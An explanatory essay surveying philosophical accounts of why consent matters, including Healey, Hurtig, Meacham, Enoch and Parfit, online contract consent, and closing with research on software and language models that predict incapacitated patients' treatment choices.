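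According to Healey, Ted should treat Mary's consent as a limit on what he may do, and they should both understand that he does. On his "Relational Model", this shared understanding is part of what makes some relationships good. Each person lets the other's consent guide them, believes that they both do so, and believes that the other believes it too. For example, Carla wants to borrow a book that Dan's mother gave him. Dan could keep the book safe with a lock, but if Carla asks him first, they both know that she is treating the decision as his, and that shared knowledge is part of what makes them good friends.

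This may also help with the case of the anaesthetised patient. She thought her surgeon would do only what she had agreed to, and he let her keep thinking so. They never had the shared understanding she believed they had, whether or not she found out. Healey limits his main claim to close relationships, such as friendships and sexual relationships, but he thinks it also matters whether a surgeon lets a patient's consent guide him, even if they have just met.

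A defender of the control view can say that Ted is inconsiderate and disrespectful, but that Mary can't complain of a lack of consent if she lets him have sex with her. Healey replies that Ted can stop being disrespectful only by letting Mary's consent guide him, so avoiding such disrespect must be one of the reasons for having rules about consent.

That seems right, but Ted's attitude is disrespectful only because the decision was already Mary's to make, so her authority must have some other source. Healey accepts that control is still central, since the two people should both understand that each respects the other's control. His account adds to the control view without replacing it.

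The addition affects the debate about whether people have to express their consent. Hurd argues that if consent matters because it expresses autonomy, it must be an act of will, which can take place in the mind alone. Healey replies that shared understanding is easier when both people can observe whether one of them has consented. He compares consent to traffic lights that two people can see, each knowing that the other can see them too. He thinks consent should be similarly public, at least between friends and lovers.

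### Does anyone need the stronger claim?

If consent matters because it gives people control, protects their integrity, keeps them from domination or makes good relationships possible, its importance is derivative, since a deeper value explains it. Self-ownership comes closer to making consent fundamentally important, if the explanation stops at "it's my body". Owens's account also comes close, because the further good it appeals to is having the power to permit, which is hardly any deeper than the power itself.

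Someone who thinks consent is fundamental can say that every explanation has to stop somewhere. If we can't say why control over one's life matters, we might as well have stopped at the patient's right to decide. That also seems closer to the patient's own complaint, which would be that the surgeon had no right to touch her, not that he had set back her interest in running her own life. But people don't usually mention the deepest reason when they complain. Someone who catches a friend lying complains about the lie, even if something further explains why lying is wrong.

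Stopping there also leaves much unexplained, such as why people can give or refuse permission to touch their bodies but not to look at the stars, and why threats and ignorance can invalidate consent. Writers who base consent's importance on something else can explain such things. Dougherty, for example, works out the conditions of valid consent from what consent is for.

The stronger claim is most attractive where violating someone's consent would increase her autonomy. The encyclopedia cites J. David Velleman's argument that having the option of euthanasia can make patients less free, because their families may press them to take it. Suppose a doctor removes that option by injecting a patient with an antidote to the lethal drug, despite her refusal. She may be freer, but he has plainly violated her consent. It is hard to say what he did wrong if consent is only a means of promoting autonomy,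 whereas if consent is fundamental, her refusal explains why the injection was wrong.

But someone can think that autonomy explains why consent matters without thinking that we should produce as much autonomy as possible. Alan Donagan, following Kant, held that nobody may interfere with a person "pursuing his conception of his happiness in whatever way seems best to him". Kant himself gives this view doubtful support, because he connected respect with what people could rationally agree to, not with what they have actually agreed to. Scanlon's approach is more useful, because the patient could reasonably reject a principle that let doctors inject her against her will whenever it would make her freer. She can then object to the injection even if it increased her autonomy, without claiming that consent is fundamental.

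## What is the case that consent is only a proxy?

Someone who thinks consent is only a proxy can still insist on it almost everywhere. A smoke alarm is valuable only because it warns people about fires, but that is reason enough to keep it working. On this view, a patient's consent is a sign that the treatment will be good for her, and requiring doctors to wait for it protects patients from bad doctors and keeps them willing to see good ones. The view also doesn't have to explain how a few words can cancel a duty, because it denies that they do.

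There is no standard account of what justifies consent rules in medicine, as *Moving from 'fully' to 'appropriately' informed consent in genomics* points out, although textbooks usually say that the rules exist to respect autonomy. This leaves room for the view that consent is only a proxy.

### Who knows best?

In the simplest version of the view, consent matters because it protects patients. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of this version usually echo John Stuart Mill in saying that patients are typically the best judges of their own good and care about it far more than their doctors do. Medical training also teaches doctors little about the rest of a patient's life. For example, a surgeon who knows how often a hand operation leaves the fingers stiff may not know that the patient plays the violin.

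A made-up example shows how much this argument can establish. Suppose 100 patients have the same illness. A treatment would raise the well-being of 70 of them by 10 units each and lower that of the other 30 by 20 units each, and the doctors can't tell in advance which patients would benefit. If they treat everyone, the net gain is 700 − 600 = 100 units.

Now suppose they treat only those who consent, and each patient judges her own case correctly with probability *p*. On average, 70*p* patients who would gain say yes, and so do 30(1 − *p*) who would lose. The total is 700*p* − 600(1 − *p*), or 1300*p* − 600.

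| Chance that a patient judges correctly | Total under the consent rule | Total if doctors treat everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 180 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 570 | 100 |
| 1 | 700 | 100 |

The consent rule does better here whenever *p* is above about 0.54, so patients only have to judge slightly better than a coin toss.

On this view, the conditions of valid consent are the conditions that make consent a reliable sign of the person's good. Disclosure and understanding matter because they raise *p*. If a proper explanation raises it from 0.6 to 0.9, the patients gain 390 units between them, so the explanation is worth giving unless the time and worry involved set each of them back by more than 3.9 units. A form too long for anyone to follow is useless because it does not raise *p*. Lies and threats matter because they break the connection between the answer and the person's good.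 When a robber's victim hands over her purse because she is afraid of the gun, her doing so is no evidence that she is better off without her money.

The example can also explain why some people want a higher standard of competence when refusing is dangerous. Suppose 95 of the patients would gain 10 and 5 would lose 20. Treating everyone yields 850, and the consent rule yields 1050*p* − 100, which is better only if *p* is above about 0.90. So when a treatment is good for nearly everybody, a patient's refusal is worth following only if she is a very good judge.

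But this version also has an unwelcome result. If these patients judge correctly 80% of the time, 23 of them will refuse, and 19 of those will be making a mistake. Treating all 23 against their will would add 110 units to the total. Hardly anyone thinks doctors may do this. The defender can reply that the total leaves out the terror of forced treatment and the effect on everyone who hears about it, and that these harms surely exceed 110 units. They probably do, but the patients' right not to be held down would then depend on the result of that calculation.

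Other people's judgement might be better than the patient's. The encyclopedia mentions Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that if several independent judges are each more likely to be right than wrong, a majority of them is more likely to be right than any one of them. For example, if three doctors are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time, more often than a patient who is right 85% of the time. In practice, doctors who trained together tend to make the same mistakes, and all three may be unaware of the violin. But the patient's relatives often do know about it, and there are several of them. Some writers defend a family-based alternative to individual consent, which they describe as Confucian, partly on these grounds, though software might one day judge better than the family too.

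Protecting patients from harm also doesn't explain every case in which people expect doctors to ask for consent. Experiments on stored tissue can't hurt the person it came from. Some patients knowingly give up their health for a religious or moral principle, so their refusal is no sign that treatment would be medically bad for them. And if everyone's welfare is what matters, it is hard to see why researchers should need consent to run a trial that would help thousands when nobody will volunteer.

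### Preventing abuse

Consent rules may also protect patients from being assaulted, deceived, coerced or exploited, and Manson and O'Neill defend them partly for this reason. A doctor who has to explain an operation and wait for an answer has fewer opportunities to do something the patient would never have agreed to.

According to the encyclopedia, this defence has gaps. Suppose a doctor gives a patient an excellent explanation that has worked well with similar patients, but this patient still thinks the operation carries no risk. Nobody is abusing him, but the doctor should try again. Or suppose a man offers a kidney only because his family has bullied him into it. The surgeon shouldn't take the kidney, even though she had no part in the bullying.

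Someone who holds the proxy view can fill the first gap by appealing to protection, since a further explanation may save the patient from a bad choice. The second gap is harder to fill. If the surgeon's only duty is not to abuse people herself, she hasn't broken it. If she should also reduce the total amount of abuse, it is strange to count abuse but not illness or death. Serious harm to someone's health is usually worse than one more deception, so a rule designed to produce the best results would often require doctors to deceive.

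### Trust

Onora O'Neill gives trust a central place in *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics* (2002), where she says that informed consent "can make a distinctive contribution to the restoration of trust". Torbjörn Tännsjö, a utilitarian, and Sissela Bok also connect the two. Eyal (2012), in *Using informed consent to save trust*, turns the idea into a simple argument:

1. People need to trust doctors and hospitals in order to seek medical advice, follow it, and take part in research.
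2. It is therefore usually wrong to put that trust at risk.
3. Coercion, deception and other violations of consent put it seriously at risk.
4. So the standard requirements of informed consent are justified.

This explanation improves on the appeal to protection because it covers violations that do no medical harm. A forced testicular examination may be safe, but patients who heard about it might stay away from doctors for years. There is also some evidence that distrust does harm. Eyal writes that many African Americans distrust medical research, for reasons that range from slavery to the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men's syphilis untreated for decades. That distrust helps explain why fewer African Americans join trials, donate organs or follow medical advice.

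It is less certain whether consent procedures increase trust. In interviews about medical research, African American participants thought the consent form was there to protect the hospital. "When you sign that paper, you sign all of your rights away," one said. Telling patients everything can also alarm them. When a surgeon admits that an experimental operation will make him rich if it works, his patient may think more about the money than about his honesty. Eyal says that only empirical research can show whether the overall effect is good.

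Patients can also trust doctors too much. Critics of the old paternalism say patients used to, and many research participants wrongly assume that a trial's main purpose is to help them. If consent rules matter only because they increase trust, there should be no reason to keep them where people already trust too much.

Eyal's deeper objection is that trust matters as much as the argument claims only if we are already committed to consent. If doctors could force everyone to have check-ups and join trials, medicine would need much less trust. We depend on people coming forward voluntarily because we already think it would be wrong to force them.

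Bok's version of the trust argument partly escapes this, because she values trust as a condition of cooperation in general and not only as a way of getting people to use medicine. Her version also helps with an objection that Roache raises against the narrower one in *Why is informed consent important?*. Money, comfortable waiting rooms and propaganda might also get people to see their doctors, but nobody thinks these are as central to medicine as consent. Comfortable waiting rooms do little for cooperation in general, and propaganda may damage it once people recognize it as propaganda.

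### The drug in the drip

The best-known challenge to the trust argument is a case in which nobody outside the medical team would ever find out that consent was violated. A patient is asleep, connected to a drip, and a nurse could add a powerful drug that he has refused. The drug would leave no trace, wouldn't react with his other drugs, and would probably make his life better overall. If she adds it, she clearly violates his consent, but she is unlikely to damage anyone's trust.

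One reply is that the law can't allow secret treatment, because people would read the law and stop trusting hospitals. That is a good reason to ban secret treatment by law, but Eyal answers that the duty of consent is about how nurses should behave, not only what we should tell them to do.

Another reply is that secrets get out. If people learned that a nurse had treated someone against his will when she felt sure of getting away with it, they might suspect that this happens all the time. Eyal says this can't always be decisive. By the same reasoning, a perfectly rational egoist would never cheat anyone, however small the chance of discovery and however large the profit, which is plainly false.

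According to Roache, Tännsjö replies that good utilitarian nurses wouldn't try such a thing. To be sure of keeping patients' trust, they have to develop "reliable habits" of respecting consent, and a nurse with a reliable habit doesn't consider with each patient whether she could get away with breaking it. This is sensible, because a nurse who does make that calculation will sometimes get it wrong.

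But the reply explains why we should want nurses to have the habit, not why it would be wrong to break it in this case. Suppose a nurse with excellent habits breaks this one once. She adds the drug, the patient improves, and nobody ever knows. On Tännsjö's view, it seems she did the best thing available, though her supervisor should worry that she was willing to do it. The patient would say that she had no right to do it. A utilitarian can answer that this conviction is itself a useful habit, learned so well that we feel it even when it serves no purpose. That is possible, but the same could be said of almost any moral conviction, so it is weak evidence that this one is mistaken. The anaesthetised patient's complaint against her surgeon raises the same difficulty.

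Eyal and Tännsjö also disagree about patients with paranoid schizophrenia. These patients are often very distrustful, so the trust argument seems to give them an especially strong claim to refuse treatment. Yet doctors sometimes treat them without consent because the patients can't decide competently. Tännsjö says that "they are few, we are many", and that the many feel safer knowing that they would get treatment if they became psychotic. Eyal replies that most people don't expect to become psychotic, so their trust is unlikely to depend much on how doctors treat psychotic patients. Even if Tännsjö is right about what reassures people, a patient's right to refuse shouldn't depend on how many others share his illness.

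Respecting an ordinary refusal only for the sake of trust seems similarly odd. A doctor might think a patient is making a terrible mistake, but let her refuse treatment only so that other people will keep going to hospital. In his own view, he is abandoning a sick person to benefit strangers. Most doctors who respect a refusal would say they are doing it for the patient.

These objections leave trust as one reason among several for requiring consent. Dickert, Eyal and colleagues argue in *Reframing Consent for Clinical Research* that consent in research has ethical functions besides respecting autonomy. A proxy theorist has to go further and say that protection, abuse prevention and trust together fully explain why consent matters. The drug in the drip is a problem for this claim, because it helps the patient and nobody finds out. Giving it could count as abuse, but only if treating someone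 without his consent is already wrong.

### Can a decision change what others may do?

Hurtig has a different kind of argument for the proxy view. He says that consent can't change what anyone may do, however useful it would be if it could. He argues against the claim that B has decisive reason not to do something before A validly consents to it, but not afterward. By "decisive reason" he means that all the reasons, taken together, favor not doing it.

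In his main example, B offers to put a large tattoo on A's face. A agrees, even though he knows that it will be expensive, very painful, ugly and permanent, that it will upset his friends and family, and that he will enjoy it only briefly. He also knows that B will make a little money.

The reasons against the tattoo are obviously much stronger than the reasons for it. Hurtig argues that A's consent is invalid whether or not A knows this. If A doesn't know it, he is missing a highly relevant fact, so his consent isn't properly informed. If he does know it, he is acting against his own better judgement, and Hurtig thinks that such weakness of will makes him incompetent.

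Hurtig thinks there is nothing special about tattoos. He sets out four possible combinations:

| | A refuses | A consents |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons favour B's act | B already had no decisive reason to hold back | B already had no decisive reason to hold back |
| Reasons oppose B's act | A has given no consent | A's consent is invalid, as with the tattoo |

Consent could make a difference only in the bottom right-hand box, and Hurtig says consent is never valid there. He concludes that people can validly consent to very little, perhaps nothing.

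He expects the reply that A's foolishness isn't serious enough to make A incompetent. But he thinks depression and drunkenness count as grounds for incompetence because they are likely to make people act irrationally, which is what A is doing.

Drunkenness can take away a person's ability to reason, while A may have that ability and use it badly. Meacham (2022), in *Utilitarianism, Altruism, and Consent*, likewise says that competence is something like whatever makes normal adults, but not dogs, answerable for what they do, and that it doesn't require perfect prudence. By Hurtig's standard, anyone who stays up too late against her better judgement is incompetent at the time.

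### The refused transfusion

Hurtig also asks how a refusal could make an act wrong. In his example, A will die without a blood transfusion. B could give him one quickly, safely and at almost no cost. A knows this but refuses because he believes that God disapproves of transfusions.

There are very strong reasons to give A the blood. He would live for many more good years, and his family would be delighted. If B still mustn't do it, something has to outweigh those reasons. If that something had nothing to do with A's refusal, it would still apply if A changed his mind, and his consent would make no difference. So it has to be the refusal itself.

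Hurtig thinks A's refusal of a transfusion can't itself be the reason not to give him one, because people refuse things for reasons. If A has no reason to refuse, his refusal would have to create a decisive reason out of nothing. If he does have a reason, that reason is what counts, and the refusal adds nothing to it. Suppose A refuses because he believes God forbids transfusions. If God does forbid them, God's command is the reason not to give A one. If God doesn't, A's belief is false, and a falsehood can't be a reason for anything.

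Perhaps B should respect A's deepest commitments, whether or not they are based on a truth. Hurtig doubts that we have to respect deep commitments as such, because gangsters have them too. But even if we do, he says, A had these commitments before B asked him. If A had agreed to the transfusion, he would have been forgetting them or behaving irrationally, so his consent would have been invalid.

If B ignores the refusal, A will probably struggle, and B could lose his job or go to prison. Hurtig agrees that these consequences are powerful reasons for B to stop, but he says A's refusal is at most an "enabling condition" that allows those reasons to exist.

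In his view, consent still matters in two ways. It can be evidence, much like testimony, since a person who refuses something often has a good reason to, though her refusal is misleading evidence if she doesn't. Requiring consent is also a good rule for selfish and ill-informed people to live under.

### Four replies to Hurtig

Hurtig attacks a stronger claim than a defender of consent needs. A's consent only has to release B from his duty to A, and the tattoo may still be wrong for other reasons. B probably shouldn't give A an ugly tattoo that A will soon regret. If he does, A can complain that B took advantage of him, but not that B tattooed him against his will. Hurtig's dilemma implies that B did the same sort of thing as a man who ties someone to a chair and tattoos him, which is hard to believe.

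Reasons also often leave several options open. Hurtig assumes, "for simplicity", that the reasons for and against an act are never exactly balanced, but his argument needs the assumption. A woman deciding whether to get a small fern tattooed on her ankle may have decent reasons either way. She could say yes or no without being ignorant or weak-willed. This is true even when the reasons aren't exactly equal. If they were equal, a £5 discount would tip the balance and make it irrational to refuse, which it plainly wouldn't.

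This doesn't explain why the tattooist has to wait for her answer. To explain that, we have to separate her reasons for giving permission from his reasons for not acting without it. Ruth has a good reason to lend Omar a novel, because he would love it, but Omar still has a decisive reason not to take it without asking. Her consent then belongs in the bottom right-hand box of Hurtig's table, although she is neither ignorant nor weak-willed. Hurtig misses this because he weighs all the reasons for and against an act together, as though the person giving permission and the person asking for it were making the same decision.

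He would presumably ask where Omar's reason comes from, if a refusal can't create one out of nothing. The best reply uses Manson's idea of a rule with a built-in exception. Omar already had a duty not to take other people's things unless they agree. In tournament chess, a player who deliberately touches one of her pieces has to move it if she legally can. Her touch triggers a rule that already existed, and consent can likewise trigger the exception built into Omar's duty.

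This also explains the transfusion case. B already had a duty not to put a needle into A unless A agreed, and A hasn't agreed. A refuses because of a belief about God, but B doesn't need to share that belief or see any merit in it, because B's reason for holding back is that the arm is A's.

Hurtig's remark about enabling conditions comes close to this reply. He accepts that some of B's reasons for stopping would disappear if A consented. If those reasons were decisive, whether B may go ahead depends on whether A consents. Consent then has the role Hurtig said it couldn't have, even if we call it an enabling condition.

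He can still demand an explanation of why we have these conditional duties. Someone could answer that people live better and trust one another more under them. But if the duty binds Omar even when breaking it would do no harm, then consent has derivative weight and isn't just a proxy. A utilitarian who wants to avoid this conclusion has to say that the duty is just a rule of thumb, which Omar may ignore whenever he can be sure of doing more good, and that raises the case of the nurse and the drip again.

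### A utilitarian who makes room for consent

Utilitarians can treat consent as more than evidence of what is good for people. Meacham starts with the standard theory, on which an act is permissible only if no alternative would produce more total well-being. On this theory, it is wrong to work overtime to buy your child a birthday present if you would lose more than the child would gain. This seems absurd, since you are free to make the sacrifice.

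Earlier writers concluded that people may disregard their own losses when they decide what to do. Meacham thinks consent is what matters. Suppose the overtime would be hard on both you and your partner, and your partner is willing.

| | You | Your partner | Your child | Total | Total, ignoring losses that people consent to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overtime | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Overtime | 8 | 8 | 11 | 27 | 31 |

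Overtime scores 29 and is still wrong if you may disregard only your own loss, but it scores 31 and becomes permissible if you may disregard the losses of everyone who agrees to them. Meacham also points out that if people could disregard only their own losses, a manager who has to approve the overtime would be obliged to stop you from making the sacrifice.

His theory lets you disregard as much or as little of a consenting person's loss as you like, and an act is permissible if it comes out best on at least one of these ways of counting. This allows modest sacrifices. Suppose you and your child each have 10. One week of overtime would leave you with 8 and your child with 11, and two weeks would leave you with 7 and your child with 12. If you had to count either all of your loss or none of it, you could work no overtime or two weeks, but not one. If you can disregard a loss of up to 2 units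 but must count a larger loss in full, one week scores 21, more than no overtime (20) or two weeks (19).

Consent must still be informed, competent and uncoerced to count. Meacham leaves open whether a person must actually consent, or whether it is enough that she would consent if she met these conditions. In his example, a man who has never come across modern medicine is bleeding to death and won't let a medic put a needle in his arm, though he would if he understood what it was for. Meacham thinks most people would feel torn, and he accepts either version of the theory.

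The theory seems to permit some terrible things. If a drowning person agrees to let you leave him in the water, you may do so, even if you could rescue him without risk or inconvenience. Meacham replies that we naturally imagine someone who is severely depressed, whose consent wouldn't count. The more clearly we specify that his consent is informed and competent, the more acceptable it seems to leave him. Meacham says much the same about a dictator who has brainwashed a whole population into agreeing to torture. If the people are still informed, competent and uncoerced, Meacham thinks it sounds more as though the dictator has convinced them, and then it isn't clear that the dictator wrongs them. I find this much harder to accept than the reply about drowning.

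A bigger problem is that consent usually lets people both accept a loss and refuse a benefit, but the theory allows only the first. Suppose the transfusion is worth 10 to the man who refuses it and makes no difference to anyone else. Meacham's theory permits B to let him die, because he agrees to the loss. But it also permits B to force the transfusion on him, because that produces the most well-being when every loss is counted. For the same reason, it permits the nurse to add the drug to the drip.

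Meacham mentions that the same adjustment could be made to a theory that includes rights, and a right over one's body would give the man a veto. But then his protection would come from the right and not from the utilitarian part of the theory.

Even so, Meacham's theory isn't a proxy view. The parents' consent makes the overtime permissible even though everyone knows it lowers the total. If their consent were only a sign of what is good for them, it would no longer matter once we knew the numbers.

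### When everyone clicks "accept"

If consent rules are justified by the good they do, the case for them depends on how well they work. In *Disconsents*, Levinson and Pozen (2026) argue that they work badly in much of American law. The law increasingly relies on consent, in areas from online shopping to criminal punishment, while people increasingly doubt that the agreements are well informed or freely made.

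Their clearest example is the online contract. In one experiment, 98% of people who signed up for a fake social media site didn't notice that they were agreeing to hand over their firstborn child. No court would enforce that clause, but with few exceptions American courts enforce the terms people routinely accept without reading, including clauses that stop them from suing. Companies also rely on this kind of agreement to collect and use personal data. Many people who click "accept" couldn't easily do without the service, and the company designs the page where they choose.

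If all 100 patients in the earlier example sign the form without reading it, doctors following the consent rule will treat all of them. The total will be 100, the same as without the rule, since the signatures don't indicate who would gain. The signatures can even do harm, because the 30 who lose may have signed away their right to complain.

Levinson and Pozen think there is constant pressure to let this happen. A legal system that needs millions of agreements, whether for software or plea bargains, can't realistically check each one carefully, so it lowers the standard for what counts as consent. The law on sex has a different problem. American courts have mostly stopped requiring proof of physical force before finding that a woman didn't consent, but they have trouble saying which other pressures count, such as the fear of losing a job or the man who pays the bills.

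They don't claim that consent is generally worse than it used to be, and they point out that nothing today compares with the old rules under which a wife gave up most of her legal rights by marrying. The "crisis" of consent they describe is a loss of public faith in it, and they say they know of no polling that measures this.

It is also evidence against bad consent rules, and a critic of the proxy view can accept that. Someone who thinks consent matters because it gives people control will say that a person who clicks "accept" on forty unread pages has very little control.

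The two sides differ more about what to do next. More than sixty years ago, the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn suggested that people who sign standard forms agree to the deal in general and to any terms that are "not unreasonable or indecent". Suppose regulators went further and wrote fair terms for every website, so that nobody had to agree to anything. On the proxy view, this would solve the problem completely if the terms were good enough. Many people who think consent matters in itself might also be happy with it, since few of us want to negotiate with a website about cookies. But they wouldn't accept regulators making people's decisions about surgery or sex, however well the regulators chose.

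## Could a good prediction of someone's choice replace consent?

If a patient's consent matters only as a sign of what is good for her, doctors should be willing to replace it with a better sign. Of the 100 patients in the earlier example, 70 would gain 10 units of well-being from a treatment and 30 would lose 20. If the patients decide for themselves and each is right 90% of the time, the total is 570 units. If the doctors instead follow software that is right about each patient 95% of the time, the total is 1300 × 0.95 − 600, or 635.

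The extra 65 units come from cases where a patient and the software disagree. If their mistakes are independent, there will be 14 such cases on average. In six of them, the patient wants the treatment but the software predicts it will harm her. The doctors can decline to treat these six without violating their consent, because consent permits treatment but doesn't oblige anyone to provide it. Declining adds 25.5 units. The other eight patients refuse a treatment that the software predicts will help them. On average, 6.65 of them would gain and 1.35 would lose, so treating all eight against their will adds another 39.5 units.

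Someone who thinks consent is only a proxy can say the doctors should first show these eight patients the prediction. A patient who learns that the software is more accurate than she is in such cases has a reason to reconsider, and if she changes her mind, the doctors can treat her with her permission. But some patients will still refuse. On the proxy view, their refusal is then only the less reliable of two signs, so the doctors need some other reason not to treat them, such as the distress of forced treatment.

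The software might instead predict what patients would say if asked. A surgeon with a perfect predictor could skip the conversation and operate on everyone who would have said yes. No patient would get an operation she would have refused, and the surgeon would have more time for surgery. To explain what is wrong with this, we need to know whether consent that people would have given can replace consent they actually gave.

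### Consent that nobody gave

Philosophers use "hypothetical consent" for consent that a person hasn't given but would give under stated conditions. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, begins with an unconscious patient who will die without a blood transfusion. Doctors normally need permission, which she can't give, but it is natural to say they may go ahead because she would have agreed if awake. He also adapts Mill's example of the unsafe bridge. You are about to step onto it and I can't warn you because we share no language, so I hold you back until an interpreter arrives. The obvious defence is that you would have agreed to this if you had known the bridge was unsafe.

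The standard objection is that hypothetical consent is not consent. It goes back to Ronald Dworkin, who objected to hypothetical contracts in the same way when he criticised John Rawls's theory of justice. Consent is a power, and a power has its effect only when someone uses it. Enoch compares appealing to hypothetical consent to telling a thirsty person that there would have been water if things had been different.

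Another complaint is that hypothetical consent does no work even where it seems to. In outline, the argument runs:

1. The transfusion is permissible because the patient would have consented to it.
2. She would have consented because she wants to live and cares about people and projects.
3. So the transfusion is permissible because she wants to live and cares about these things.
4. So her hypothetical consent does nothing to justify it.

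Enoch accepts the argument's first three steps but denies that the fourth follows. Substances with quite different structures can dissolve in water. "It dissolves in water" may therefore explain why a fertiliser reached a plant's roots better than a description of its molecules would, because anything else that dissolved would have got there too. Similarly, the patient might have agreed to the transfusion out of love of life, blind obedience to doctors, or a wish to finish her philosophy paper. If the doctors may treat her whatever her reason would have been, then what matters to them is that she would have agreed.

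This reply only shows that hypothetical consent could matter. Enoch says that to find out whether it does, we have to ask why actual consent matters and whether hypothetical consent can serve the same purpose. Hypothetical water is useless because the purpose of water is to quench thirst, but consent may have more than one purpose.

### Deep commitments and the final say

Enoch imagines two more unconscious patients who need blood, neither of whom would have agreed to a transfusion. One is a Christian Scientist with a strong religious commitment to refusing it. The other is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks the doctors may treat the man who fears needles, but he finds treating the Christian Scientist much more troubling.

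Enoch explains the difference with Harry Frankfurt's idea that people have desires about their own desires. The Christian Scientist wants to be someone who refuses, while the other patient would probably love to be rid of his fear. If he passes out, the doctors' main problem is solved because they no longer have to hold him down, but if she passes out, they would still be acting against something close to the centre of who she is. This difference doesn't depend on her refusal being more rational, because we can suppose that both patients would change their minds if they were fully rational. Nor does it depend on her being more upset afterwards, since her religion might forbid accepting blood without implying that it is bad to have received it.

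Enoch calls the value at stake non-alienation, which means that a person's life fits her own deep commitments, whoever makes the decision. Hypothetical consent can serve this value, provided we ask what she would agree to if she still had those commitments but not a fear she would rather be without.

A good prediction of someone's choice can't give that person sovereignty, or the final say. In Enoch's example, a daughter won't pass her father the salt because she is worried about his health. None of his deep commitments depends on salt, but it is his dinner, and if he insists, she should pass it. Even if he would have chosen differently under better conditions, that doesn't justify her refusal, because his actual decision is the one that counts.

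The distinction explains why the transfusion is easy to justify. The unconscious patient isn't making a decision that the doctors could overrule, so they only have to consider whether the treatment fits her commitments. The bridge is slightly harder, because you are awake and where you walk is up to you. Holding you back fits your commitments, since you don't want to fall, and it interferes with your sovereignty only until the interpreter arrives. If you then say that you know the bridge is rotten and want to cross anyway, I can't justify holding you back by saying that you would have agreed to stay if you had been more cautious.

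Sex is the clearest case in which people need the final say. Enoch thinks that once someone has said no, no claim of the form "but she would have consented if…" can make sex with her permissible. Similarly, he thinks a dictator who governed in line with everybody's deep commitments would still be a dictator.

Enoch leaves open how sovereignty relates to living by one's own commitments. Sovereignty might matter in itself, or only because people who have the final say usually live by their own commitments. If the second is true, sovereignty is itself a proxy, and software that knew people's commitments better than they did would weaken the case for asking them. The salt example counts against the proxy view, because the father should get his way even though none of his commitments is involved. A defender of that view could reply that the daughter should keep up a useful habit of deferring to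 him, much as Tännsjö said of nurses.

Not asking someone can wrong them even when they would certainly say yes. Enoch borrows an example from Pallikkathayil about an absent colleague who would gladly lend you a book but would resent your taking it without asking. He has a complaint even if you correctly predicted his answer. How serious the complaint is depends on what is at stake. Hardly anyone would mind a stranger tapping them on the shoulder to wake them at the last stop on a train line. A surgeon who operates without asking for consent does something much worse, even if every one of his patients would have agreed.

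### What people could rationally accept

Kant seems to offer a different way to do without actual consent. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, he says that someone who borrows money on a false promise treats the lender in a way the lender cannot possibly agree to. On one common reading, the lender can't agree because the trick works only if he doesn't know about it. If he knew the borrower wouldn't repay him, he could give the money away, but he couldn't accept the promise as real. On this reading, deception and coercion are wrong because they leave the victim no chance to agree or refuse.

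In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit defended the principle that it is wrong to treat people in any way to which they could not rationally consent. He thought the important question was whether a person would have good enough reasons to accept the act if she knew the relevant facts and the choice were hers. In one of his examples, an earthquake has trapped two people, and a rescuer can save either one person's life or the other person's leg. Parfit thought the second person could rationally choose either to keep her leg or to lose it so that the rescuer could save the stranger's life.

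So people can often rationally consent to each of two acts when only one of them can happen. When reasons allow either choice, actual consent settles the matter. The woman who was deciding whether to have a small fern tattooed on her ankle could rationally have said yes or no. A tattooist who inks the fern while she sleeps does something she could rationally have consented to, but he wrongs her because she didn't consent. Parfit's principle rules out some acts, and he agreed that some others are wrong without the person's actual consent.

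What someone would consent to if she were rational can also differ from what she would actually say. The Christian Scientist would refuse a transfusion if she woke up, but she might have excellent reasons to accept one. Doctors who relied on those reasons would be following their own view of what matters, not hers. Enoch suspects that hypothetical consent adds least when the condition is "if she had been rational", because asking what a rational person would accept may just be a way of asking what there is most reason to do.

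### Software that predicts patients' choices

Researchers have started to build tools that predict what patients would choose when they can't decide for themselves. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, cite studies in which a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lacked the capacity to make a key decision when doctors needed one.

Annette Rid and David Wendler set out the first detailed proposal in 2014. Researchers would survey large numbers of people about which treatments they would want in various situations, and work out how the answers vary with age, religion, education and so on. When a patient with no advance directive lost capacity, a statistical model would estimate what someone like her would probably want. Rid and Wendler suggested that the estimate could help relatives and doctors discuss the decision, determine her treatment unless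 a relative objected, or determine it unless there was a compelling reason to think it went against her values.

Critics objected that this treats a patient as a sample of her age group and religion. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* therefore proposed using a large language model, an AI system trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Developers would train it further on the patient's own emails, blog posts and medical records to make a "digital psychological twin". The article opens with a 26-year-old woman who has been in a vegetative state for six months. Her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would have wanted doctors to keep her alive. With such a model, they could compare a prediction of her choice with what they remember of her.

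Nobody can check a prediction of a patient's choice with a patient who can't speak. As *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains, researchers instead give competent people hypothetical scenarios, ask what treatment they would want, and ask relatives to guess their answers. In a review of 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives, the relatives were wrong about a third of the time. Accuracy varies widely between studies. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median of 71% and a range from 33% to 100%. Talking about treatment wishes beforehand may not help much, according to research summarised in *I Wish I Knew*.

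| Who or what made the prediction | What it was about | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives | Treatment in hypothetical scenarios, mostly to keep the patient alive | About two-thirds |
| Machine learning on survey data | Whether Swiss participants would want resuscitation | Up to 70.6% |
| GPT-4, given 28 earlier choices | A further 20 choices between cancer treatments | About 70% |
| A language model that people had trained themselves | Whether they would want resuscitation in five scenarios | 86.7% agreement |

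The Swiss result comes from *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which presents the first working version of Rid and Wendler's idea to use machine learning. Two of its researchers, Starke and Jox, had earlier doubted that language models could make such predictions. The study used data on 1,811 people, and all three of its models predicted people's wishes better than their partners did. This is the fairest comparison in the table, because the partners and the models were predicting the same people's answers. The success is still modest, because if 65% of a group want resuscitation, always guessing "yes" will be right 65% of the time.

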